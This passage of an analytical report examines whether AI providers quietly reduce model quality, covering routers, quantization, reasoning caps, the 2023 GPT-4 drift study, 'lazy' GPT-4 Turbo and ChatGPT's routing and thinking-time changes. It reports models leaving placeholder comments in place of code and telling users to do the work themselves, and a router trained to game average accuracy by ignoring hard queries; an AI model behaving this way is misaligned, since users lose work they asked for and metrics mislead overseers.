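The small model now handles about 87% of the queries. If the two models cost as much as Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 do for the example request in the first section, the router saves about 85%. That saving comes with a loss of only 2.8 points, but 2 of those points come from one query in fifteen. Someone who asks only easy questions will hardly notice a change, while someone who asks only hard ones gets wrong answers 40% of the time instead of 30%. These two users would disagree about whether the assistant got worse, even though each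 described their own experience accurately.

The average also depends on the test questions. If only 5% of them were hard, the same router would appear to lose less than 1.5 points. A company can therefore miss real harm by testing on the wrong questions. Anthropic's first internal tests of its word limit showed no loss, but a broader set of tests later showed one.

A router can learn to ignore hard queries because its training rewards a high average. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a case in which the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of queries, so a router could reach 79.3% accuracy by always choosing it. The trained router almost always did. It sent 621 hard queries to the smallest model and only one query to a larger model than it needed. When it did distinguish between queries, it relied mainly on their length. Routers trained on random data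 reached the same accuracy.

When the researchers trained a router to give equal weight to each type of query, it recognised some of the hard ones, but its overall accuracy dropped to 41.6%. Choosing between the two routers by overall accuracy would have meant keeping the one that ignored hard queries.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that sending a simple query to a strong model wastes money and time, while sending a hard one to a weak model risks a wrong answer. With a flat subscription, the provider bears the extra expense of the first mistake, and the user bears the risk of a wrong answer from the second. The survey also describes routers that increasingly choose the most expensive model as their budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do.

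### Quantization

How much quantization harms quality depends on how many bits a provider rounds a model's numbers to and on which numbers it rounds. The provider can round the parameters, which usually occupy 16 bits each, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes from them.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) compared quantization methods on several open reasoning models. It recommends two settings as lossless, one with 8 bits for both parameters and activations, and one with 4 bits for parameters and 16 for activations. A report that a company serves its model "at 4 bits" would therefore not by itself show that the answers got worse.

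On a busy server, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, rounding only the parameters saves little time, because speeding up the arithmetic generally requires rounding the activations too. A provider with full batches therefore has more to gain from the 8-bit setting than from the 4-bit one. To get the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic, the provider would also have to round the activations to 4 bits, which is not among the settings the paper recommends as lossless.

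Quantization did more damage on harder tasks than on easier ones. It also did more damage to models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The paper does not establish why. Both findings are relevant to commercial assistants, since developers commonly train reasoning models this way and people use them for difficult work. Testing a quantized model only on simple questions could miss the damage.

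*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that quantized models often write more reasoning before they answer. In a test with Qwen3-30B, an open model, the reasoning grew more on questions the unquantized model had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong, especially at 3 bits. The quantized model apparently needed extra steps to reach answers that the original had found more directly.

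If quantization halves the cost of a token but makes the model write 20% more of them, the provider saves 40% instead of 50%. Subscribers wait longer for the extra tokens, and customers who pay per token also pay for them. If the provider also limits the length of the reasoning, the extra tokens will make a quantized model reach the limit more often, so two measures that are harmless separately may lower quality when combined.

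### Reasoning effort

Cutting the example request from 8,000 reasoning tokens to 2,000 reduced its price by two thirds. The effect on the answer depends on how much reasoning the question needs.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) measured accuracy over a wide range of reasoning lengths by making a model continue whenever it was about to stop reasoning. The model got 82.2% of the questions right with an average of 385 reasoning tokens, 87.3% with 1,100, and only 70.3% with 15,980. Cutting reasoning from 15,980 tokens to 1,100, a 93% reduction, would raise accuracy by 17 points, while cutting it further to 385 would lower accuracy by about 5 points. In the formula that Gundogan and colleagues use for a provider's incentives, accuracy rises and levels off but never falls, so the formula leaves out the range in which a provider could save money and improve the answer at once.

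The best amount of reasoning varies greatly with difficulty. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. If those figures applied to the example request, the cut to 2,000 tokens would not reduce accuracy on an easy problem but would leave far too few tokens for a hard one. As with routing, an average over both would understate the harm to people with hard problems.

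Models don't match their effort to the problem very well by themselves. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that they tend to reason too long about simple problems and not enough about complex ones. In principle, a provider could save a good deal by shortening the reasoning only on simple problems, but it would have to identify those problems in advance, and routers are not good at that.

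It is less certain that long reasoning itself makes answers worse. Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than correct ones, but hard problems could cause both. Suppose 60 of 100 problems are easy, and a model finishes each of them within 2,000 tokens and gets 90% right. It needs longer for the other 40 and gets half right. Its accuracy is 74% overall and 50% on the problems that took longer, even though the longer reasoning made no answer worse.

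*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested this explanation on several small reasoning models. Accuracy among unfinished attempts fell after about 2,000 tokens, as in earlier work. The researchers separated the possible causes and found that the decline came from a change in which problems were left.

*When More Thinking Hurts* compares cases where a 32-billion-parameter model extended its reasoning on its own with cases where the researchers forced it to continue. Accuracy fell at nearly the same rate in both, from about 54% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47% or 48% at 12,000 to 16,000. The paper takes this match as confirmation that overthinking occurs naturally, but accuracy would also fall in the natural case if the model reasoned longest about the hardest problems. Better evidence that more reasoning can hurt comes from making a model continue on the same questions, as in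 *Does Thinking More always Help?*, but a model forced to continue may behave differently from one that decides for itself when to stop.

The evidence that too little reasoning hurts on hard problems is stronger. A strict cap is an especially crude way to reduce reasoning because it can cut the model off before it reaches an answer, whereas a model at a lower effort setting can still finish its reasoning. In one test in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a limit of 4,096 tokens stopped 44% of attempts before they finished, and a limit of 16,384 stopped 11%.

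### Agents with a fixed budget

Agents show a similar pattern when researchers limit the number of steps. *EpiBench* (2026) tested agents on research tasks with a limit of 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Agents succeeded more often with 10 calls than with 5, but raising the limit to 15 barely changed the results. With a limit of 5, many agents ran out of steps while they were still collecting evidence. With a limit of 10, most failures had other causes, such as misreading the evidence or failing to combine it, and extra steps did not fix those. Bai and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of coding agents stopped rising at intermediate cost.

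A provider could therefore lower a generous limit without doing much harm, but lowering it slightly further might suddenly stop many tasks halfway. The threshold depends on the task. A limit of 10 would be ample for looking up a few facts but far too low for a large programming job.

Data from completed tasks are a poor guide to how low a company can safely set a limit on response length. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) gives agents at most 1,024 tokens per response and ends the attempt if a response reaches that limit. In 9,841 successful attempts, the median response had 152 tokens and 99% had no more than 476. These figures leave out the responses that needed more room, because an attempt that hit the limit could not succeed. The paper acknowledges that the limit is tight for some models whose reasoning counts towards it, and it repeats the test with limits up to sixteen times as high.

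The effect of a budget also depends on whether the agent is told about it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that allowing web-search agents more tool calls did not alone improve their results. They did better when the software regularly told them their remaining budget, because they could then adapt their plans and decide how much to verify. For example, an agent told that it has two steps left can use them to write up what it has found, when it might otherwise keep opening web pages until it runs out of steps and leave the user with nothing.

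## User complaints and informal tests: "lazy" GPT-4 and later cases

The researchers who ran these experiments knew what they had changed, but people who use ChatGPT or Claude see only the answers. Since at least 2023, users who thought the answers had gotten worse have complained and run their own tests.

### The 2023 drift study

By July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had declined since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. The three researchers, who also designed the FrugalGPT cascade, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its cheaper sibling GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions to developers, so the researchers could send old and new the same questions. Their revised paper gives these results for GPT-4:

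| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in an interval | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Answering questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Giving an opinion when a survey asks for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |

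GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, for example.

To see how much the answers varied by chance, Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. The two runs differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the opinions changed from March to June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that neither this study nor several later ones report the smallest change they could reliably detect. This omission hardly matters for the 33-point fall on 1,000 prime-number questions, but it might matter for the 4-point change on the medical exam.

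The change was clearest in the two mathematics tasks, where the prompts told GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering. One task asked about prime numbers and the other about happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1, as with 13, which gives 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1. In March, GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters for a prime-number question and 2,164 for a happy-number question. In June, it averaged 4 and 10 characters, giving just the answer.

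When the happy numbers prompt did not ask for reasoning, the March version got 27.0% right and the June version got 32.0%. The June version was therefore no worse at answering directly, and nearly all of the drop came from its failure to write out the steps.

On these questions GPT-4 did less computation than before and made more mistakes, so its reduced effort lowered quality. But this is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to save money, because shorter answers reduced its revenue from developers as well as the cost of serving ChatGPT's subscribers. The June version also wrote 20% more text than the March version when asked for code, which is evidence against a general effort to shorten answers.

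### Changed behaviour and lost capability

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that many readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which can take months and is too expensive to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, a cheaper kind of training that developers repeat regularly, then shapes how the model responds. After fine-tuning, a model may no longer do something in response to a particular prompt, even though it still can.

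Their main example was the prime number test. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. GPT-4's accuracy in that version fell from about 97% to under 3% (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. Neither version of GPT-4 was really testing for primes. Even when the March version wrote out its steps, it often listed the possible divisors and concluded that none worked, without doing the divisions.

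Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4 still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results probably differ because the researchers chose different kinds of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in 5 or an even digit. The March version did recognise such numbers in the answers that the researchers inspected. If it still got 97% of the primes right, it must have got about 71% of the composites right, only slightly more than it would have got by checking the last digit alone. The June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite. GPT-4 had therefore stopped doing some easy checks by June, but it was not good at the harder ones even in March.

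The share of working code dropped because the June version put formatting marks around its programs, probably so that chat windows would display them properly, and the automatic judge rejected anything that was not pure code. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the study for not checking whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from the answers in the revised paper, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version. With so few problems, the improvement may be partly luck, but there is no sign of a decline.

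Formatting also distorted the largest improvement in the table. The March version often found the answer to the Wikipedia questions but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

A product that ran GPT-4's code directly would still have broken in June, however good the code was. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. In a talk that October, they noted that slightly different prompts would bring the old abilities back. That doesn't help users much if they don't know that their prompt has stopped working.

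Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that he and his co-authors on the study were not suggesting that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse on purpose. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Changes in behaviour are easiest to tell apart from changes in capability when two versions are built on the same pre-trained model. Both may change when a provider moves its users to a different model, such as the cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI introduced in November 2023.

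### Unfinished work from GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4's successor, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted longer inputs and had more recent knowledge. By late January 2024, over 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to it, according to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024).

Complaints about incomplete answers grew in late November. Programmers who asked for a complete program got one with comments such as "add logic here" in place of code, so they could see that it was unfinished. Science Times reports that on the day after Thanksgiving, ChatGPT told one user to fill in the rest of the data himself. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found in informal tests that the system could still do a task but suggested that the user do it, according to CIO Dive.

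On 8 December OpenAI used the official ChatGPT account on X to acknowledge feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". The company said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. In further posts, collected in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI said that perhaps only some prompts were affected and that its employees could take a long time to notice such patterns.

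If the statement was accurate, a new version of the model did not cause the increase in complaints after Thanksgiving. Either people needed a few weeks to notice behavior that GPT-4 Turbo had from the start, or something else had changed. OpenAI can also change the instructions and limits in ChatGPT's harness without changing the model, and the statement did not mention those. OpenAI published no measurements with the statement.

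### The winter-break test

Some users suggested that ChatGPT had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. This is possible because ChatGPT's hidden instructions can include the date, and language models imitate the text they were trained on.

On 11 December the developer Rob Lynch posted the results of a test, which Willison (2023) quotes. Lynch repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task, with a system prompt that gave the date as either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December (he gives no unit), a difference of about 5%. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 0.000000228. If the date made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in four million such tests.

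The AI researcher Ian Arawjo replied a day later that he could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240. He also objected that a t-test was invalid because the lengths of the answers did not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This second objection is weak because the test compares average lengths, and averages over hundreds of answers follow a bell curve quite closely even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are extremely long.

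Arawjo's failure to reproduce Lynch's result is more serious. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 for the length of a single answer. With that much variation, a test with 240 answers for each month would detect a gap of the size Lynch found about 96% of the time, and a test with 240 answers in all would detect it about 74% of the time. Arawjo could have been unlucky, or a difference in the prompt or settings could have mattered. But if the effect depends on such details, it cannot explain complaints from people using all kinds of prompts.

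Lynch also compared only two months on one task. Small changes in wording often change a model's output, so he would have needed to test the other ten months to show that December was special. Zaharia considered it possible that December's training text was less detailed but told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". Chance alone would rarely produce such a low p-value unless Lynch had tried many comparisons first. The small size of the effect is a better reason for doubt, because making an answer 5% shorter is much less serious than leaving out a program's main function.

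### Measuring laziness in code

Aider, an open-source programming tool that works with many companies' models, provided a test closer to users' complaints. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks in which the model has to move a piece of code within a large file. The model doesn't have to write anything new, so if it leaves code out, it has not finished copying. An automatic check compares the number of elements in the moved code with the number in the original, which catches a comment like "include original method body" in place of the code.

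GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and wrote placeholder comments in 12 tasks. Aider then had the model write its edits as a "unified diff", a standard notation for file changes that is usually read by programs. With this format, the model passed 61% and wrote placeholder comments in 4 tasks. As with the prime numbers, changing the prompt was enough to show that the model could do more than its behaviour had suggested.

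The "3X" in the title refers to the drop from 12 to 4 in the number of tasks with placeholder comments. The pass rate is a broader measure. At first, 71 tasks failed but only 12 contained a placeholder comment, so most failures must have had other causes or taken other forms. With the new format, about 36 more tasks passed, but only 8 fewer contained placeholders.

The older GPT-4 from June 2023 passed 26% with the first format and 59% with the second, although 28% of the files were too large for it to read. Among the files it could read, it passed about 36% and 82%, well above GPT-4 Turbo's rates for the whole set. This comparison favours the older model because smaller files are probably easier and because Aider had built the benchmark from tasks that tended to make GPT-4 Turbo leave code out. On Aider's earlier set of 133 short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo solved more on the first try than the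 older versions had and was lazy on only two or three, so people with short programs may never have encountered the problem.

Aider also benchmarked a prompt in which the user was blind, had no hands and promised a $2,000 tip. Scores fell with both formats. This contradicted a popular remedy, as Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* stated as fact that ChatGPT works better if the user claims to have no hands. Users who believed in such tricks had probably tried them once or twice and remembered the successes.

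### An update and a claim of improvement

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. In its announcement, OpenAI said the model completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was meant to reduce "laziness", but did not explain what caused the problem or give any figures.

Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reached the opposite conclusion. The January model scored better than the November one with the old format but worse with unified diffs, the format that worked best for both models. The scores also include other kinds of failure, so they support the claim that the January model was worse at these tasks more firmly than the claim that it was lazier. A user on the forum of the code editor Cursor cited the result in a post titled *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, and said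 he had dropped a plan to buy Cursor for his whole team because it relied on the Turbo models.

On 4 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy". He gave no evidence, but Aider's test of the January model does not refute his claim, because he was writing about a newer update and ChatGPT does not run in Aider's harness. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found that the version OpenAI released in April scored worse than every earlier GPT-4 model and seemed much more prone to leaving code out than the previous Turbo versions. If OpenAI did fix the problem in ChatGPT, the fix did not last in the models it sold to developers.

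### Which explanation fits best

The move to GPT-4 Turbo fits the timing of the complaints and Aider's comparison with the older model. The Decoder mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had further distilled GPT-4 (trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one) to cut costs. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI has not published the size of either model. GPT-4 Turbo's lower price does suggest that it was cheaper to run.

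OpenAI pointed to the unpredictability of training. It said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style, refusals and test results. This is compatible with the first explanation, since OpenAI may have built a cheaper model that turned out to have an unwanted habit. OpenAI's account is plausible, given how much GPT-4's behaviour had changed between March and June, but only OpenAI had the training records that could confirm it.

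The date in the prompt explains very little of the reported laziness. Users had complained about GPT-4 since the summer, and Aider found placeholders in tests unrelated to the season. If December were the cause, the problem should have disappeared in January.

Random variation must account for some of the complaints. Suppose a model leaves 2% of programs unfinished, about the rate on Aider's short exercises, and a million people each ask it for 20 programs a week. Even if nothing has changed, about 7,000 of them will get three or more unfinished programs in a given week, and the model will seem to them to have suddenly become lazy.

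Expectations probably rose too. Narayanan and Kapoor report that sceptics in the summer of 2023 favoured the explanation that people noticed more of ChatGPT's limits the more they used it. People who trust an assistant also give it harder work, so it fails more often even if it hasn't changed. Rising expectations can explain a slow growth in complaints about any model, but not why two versions performed differently on the same 89 tasks.

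The evidence best supports the view that behaviour really changed with GPT-4 Turbo, and that chance and the attention it received made the change look larger than it was. OpenAI acknowledged the incomplete work in December and again in January. Nobody established that saving money was the reason for it.

The case for a cost motive was that OpenAI benefited from shorter answers. Louise Matsakis of Semafor argued that OpenAI saved more money the lazier its chatbot got, and cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. GPT-4 Turbo did no hidden reasoning, so it generated only the visible answer, and half a program cost roughly half as much to generate as a whole one. But follow-up requests for the missing half would have offset part of the saving, and OpenAI earned less from developers when the output was shorter. OpenAI may well have built GPT-4 Turbo to reduce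 costs, but the placeholders could still have had another cause.

### What a wave of complaints can prove

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, subscribers filled the replies to its employees' posts with complaints. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that the company had released the model only to business customers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models first, could not use it. Altman apologised, and Astra reached paying subscribers soon afterwards.

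These complaints were good evidence of what they alleged, because anyone can see whether a model appears in the menu. A single screenshot would have been almost as convincing as a thousand posts. A claim that Astra's answers have become worse is harder to check, because it compares today's answers with remembered ones, usually to different questions.

The number of such claims is weak evidence by itself, since people with bad experiences are more likely to post than people for whom everything worked. In the example of the million users, suppose that one in ten of those with three or more unfinished programs posts about it, which makes about 700 posts in an ordinary week. If the model gets slightly worse and leaves 3% of programs unfinished instead of 2%, about 21,000 people have three or more unfinished programs that week, and the number of posts triples to 2,100. A small decline can therefore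 cause a large jump in complaints. But the number of posts also triples if the model stays the same and a popular thread encourages three in ten of these users to post instead of one in ten.

The way OpenAI released Astra also makes complaints harder to interpret. The first users were companies with access to Daybreak, while later users included people with a $20 subscription, who have different tasks and habits. If early reactions were better than later ones, the change in users could be the reason. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of trusted security experts. A subscriber who had read about its perfect score on a hacking benchmark and then got a refusal might mistake an announced safety restriction for hidden cost-cutting. OpenAI had also promoted Astra as a generational leap, which made disappointment more likely.

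*Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains a more detailed complaint. A customer described about a week of worse results with GPT-5.5. His team had used the model almost exclusively since its release, at its "xhigh" effort setting, on several software projects. They also noticed faster replies and much higher use of context, the text the model takes in. They were throwing away most of what it wrote.

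The setting and the kind of work stayed the same, which rules out some innocent explanations. A smaller model or less reasoning would be expected to produce faster replies and worse results, although replies also speed up when servers are less busy. The higher use of context is evidence against a cost-saving change, since it makes each request more expensive to serve, and an overfull context could itself have made the results worse. The customer could not say exactly when the trouble began, and he was answering someone who had already reported a decline, which may have influenced his judgement. If his team had saved a few old tasks and run them again, they could have compared the results directly.

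Such reports may be accurate, since models do change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Complaints have also led companies to real faults. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* traced some of the autumn 2025 complaints about its coding agent to several smaller problems. Users had noticed that something was wrong but could not see which part of the product was responsible.

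## Product records: routing, fallback models and usage limits

Providers publish some information that users can't work out from the answers they get. OpenAI publishes release notes for ChatGPT and, with each major model, a system card (a technical report on the model's abilities and safety). Its executives also explain changes on X. These records are good evidence of what OpenAI changed and when, since a company has little reason to invent a change that weakened its product. They are weaker evidence of why, because OpenAI chooses which reasons to give. They can also omit changes.

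### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and introduced a router for nearly all ChatGPT users. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them in real time. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools such as web search, and what the user explicitly asks for. Writing "think hard about this" makes the router more likely to pick the reasoning model.

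OpenAI keeps training the router on data from real use, including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. But users who don't notice a mistake have no reason to switch, and they can prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. At launch, only paying users could choose a model from a menu, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, so free users could not show dissatisfaction by switching.

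The system card doesn't list cost among the router's signals, but OpenAI did not publish the threshold at which the router uses the more expensive model. OpenAI could therefore use reasoning for many questions or for few with the same signals. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a summary of the launch, lists the router's architecture among the details the company did not disclose.

Once users reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. The system card compares several of the models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web search:

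| Model | Role in ChatGPT | Successor to | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast answers | GPT-4o | 46% | 47% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions | o3 | 55% | 40% |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Fallback for fast answers | GPT-4o mini | not given | not given |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Fallback for reasoning | o4-mini | 22% | 26% |

A subscriber who fell back from gpt-5-thinking to its mini version would have got 60% fewer correct answers on these questions. The mini version also gave fewer wrong answers, because it apparently declined to answer about half the time. The loss on ordinary requests was probably smaller, because ChatGPT can search the web by default, and recalling facts without a search is hard for a small model, which has less room to store them.

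The effect of a fallback also depends on how high the limit is. Five days after the launch, OpenAI gave subscribers to its $20 Plus plan 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking before the mini version took over. That is about 430 a day, so few people can have reached the fallback in ordinary use. OpenAI warned at the same time that it might have to change the limits depending on usage.

### The failure on launch day

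Many people were disappointed with GPT-5 on its first day. On 8 August, Sam Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and was out of service for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Altman didn't explain what happened to queries while the router was down. Most likely, questions that needed reasoning went to the fast model. Users would then have noticed a real fault but been unable to identify it, because a weak model, a broken router and a working router with a high threshold for using the reasoning model can all produce the same poor answer when the product doesn't show which model wrote it.

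In the same post, Altman said OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary", or threshold, so that people would get the right model more often. He did not say whether this meant more reasoning or less. He also promised that ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. Plus subscribers would get twice the planned usage limits and could continue to use GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced.

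OpenAI delivered some of this within days. On 12 August it added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. People who chose Thinking no longer depended on the router. OpenAI wrote that most people would want Auto. In that mode, the amount of computation they got still depended on the router's threshold.

The broken router accounts for only some of the complaints. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman admits missteps in GPT-5 rollout as OpenAI pushes updates* (2025) reports that many users found the improvements incremental and the model too formal. On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5's tone warmer, a change unrelated to routing. People who missed GPT-4o's manner would have been unhappy even if every question had gone to the right model.

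Cost is a poor explanation for the fault, because OpenAI disclosed it within a day and it spoiled the launch of the company's most important product. But computing power was certainly scarce. A week later Altman told journalists "We're out of GPUs" (the chips that run the models) and said developer traffic had doubled in 48 hours. OpenAI therefore had a reason to set the router's threshold high, but it also had a reason to set it low because users were disappointed.

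### Did routing give people more or less?

Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* quotes an analysis by SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the subscription estimates in the second section. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI can serve users more cheaply by sending them to mini versions of its models. The lower cost is an effect of the design, but OpenAI has not said it is the purpose.

Altman argued that routing gave many people more computation than before. He posted on X on 10 August that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Before GPT-5, users had to select reasoning themselves, and hardly any did. ChatGPT had nearly 700 million weekly users, so if the figures are right, the router made answers more expensive to produce for several million people.

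The figures count people who got any reasoning during a day, though, and don't measure how much they got. Suppose that 7 of 100 Plus users each used to send 20 questions a day to a reasoning model, for a total of 140. If the router then gives 24 users an average of 5 reasoned answers each, the total falls to 120 although the number of users has more than tripled. The heavy users, who are also the most likely to complain, would lose out. Altman did not publish the number of reasoned answers or their average length, so his post shows that reasoning reached more people but not that ChatGPT did more of it overall.

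Nearly all the company's free users were ignoring the expensive options in the old menu, which weakens the claim that the router was only a way to save money. A company with that sole aim could have left the menu in place.

### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began using the router for safety. OpenAI confirmed in its 3 October release note that it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. Reasoning costs more than a fast answer, so cost savings cannot explain this change.

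In its October note, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send the sensitive parts of conversations to a different, faster model, GPT-5 Instant, when a user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and found that it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such conversations. OpenAI worked on this update with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that it reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

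According to these statements, OpenAI used training in place of the extra reasoning and cut computation without losing quality, at least by its own tests. It gave helpfulness and speed as its reasons, and the change also lowered the cost of serving the model.

A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could get part of a conversation from GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI announced the practice in its release notes, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", but someone who didn't read the notes and had no reason to ask could easily believe that GPT-4o was still answering. The safety rationale for the switch is good, but it still replaces the model the user selected.

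### The end of automatic routing

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. It announced the change at the end of the release note for a new model, GPT-5.2. Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice".

The option to select Thinking does little for people who never open the menu. According to Altman's figures, fewer than 1% of free users used reasoning on a given day when they had to select it. If free users went back to rarely selecting it, most of those who had been getting reasoning through the router stopped getting it. The Decoder also observed in 2026 that users had largely ignored the model switcher.

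This change is stronger evidence of a cost motive than the router's introduction. It probably reduced the computation spent on people who pay little or nothing. Giving users more choice doesn't explain it well, because OpenAI could have added a manual setting and kept automatic routing as the default, as it had for paying users in August. But people with simple questions also like fast answers, and OpenAI published no figures on cost, waiting time or quality before and after the change. OpenAI announced the change publicly, but its note presented it as a gain and didn't mention that some people would get less reasoning.

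Paying users kept automatic routing until August 2026, when one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began handling both quick replies and longer reasoning for Plus and Pro. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that the update also added a slider for reasoning effort. A year earlier, OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to integrate the models into one.

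With a single model, OpenAI can still vary the computation by changing how long the model reasons at each slider position. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted quick and deep answers to feel like the same model rather than two with different tones. Users get more control but lose a clue they had under the old system, when an attentive user could tell from a sudden change of tone that the router had switched models.

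Model names have also become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ordinary chats used new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller relative Luna, while Codex, the company's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer tasks, still used the July versions under the same names. Whether "GPT-5.6 Sol" had changed therefore depended on the product.

### Changes to the default thinking time

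OpenAI has also changed how long its reasoning models work once the user or the router has chosen them. On 17 September 2025 it gave subscribers a setting for GPT-5's thinking time. The new default, "Standard", was shorter than the level Plus users had before, which was renamed "Extended". Users who wanted the earlier level had to select "Extended" once, and ChatGPT remembered their choice. OpenAI announced the change the same day, explained how to undo it, and said the reason was that some users found the answers too slow.

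OpenAI made its next reduction on 10 January 2026, when it cut reasoning time on Standard and on Light, an even shorter setting available to Pro users. This time it did not publish a release note until 4 February, a day after another small cut to Standard. By then subscribers had been receiving less reasoning for 25 days under an unchanged label.

The January update had also lowered the Extended setting. OpenAI called this unintentional and restored the earlier level on 4 February. The reduction affected users who had explicitly asked for more computation. A subscriber who complained in January that Extended had become less thorough may well have been right, but could not have confirmed it from the settings on the screen.

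The thinking-time note is some of the clearest documentary evidence of reduced effort in ChatGPT. It shows that OpenAI reduced reasoning and disclosed the change late. It contains no measurements of quality, and a modest cut in reasoning does not always lower quality. OpenAI said that users preferred faster responses and that it regularly adjusts thinking time based on experiments. Speed is a believable reason for lowering the Standard thinking time, but not for delaying the announcement.

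### The October 2026 update of GPT-6 Luna

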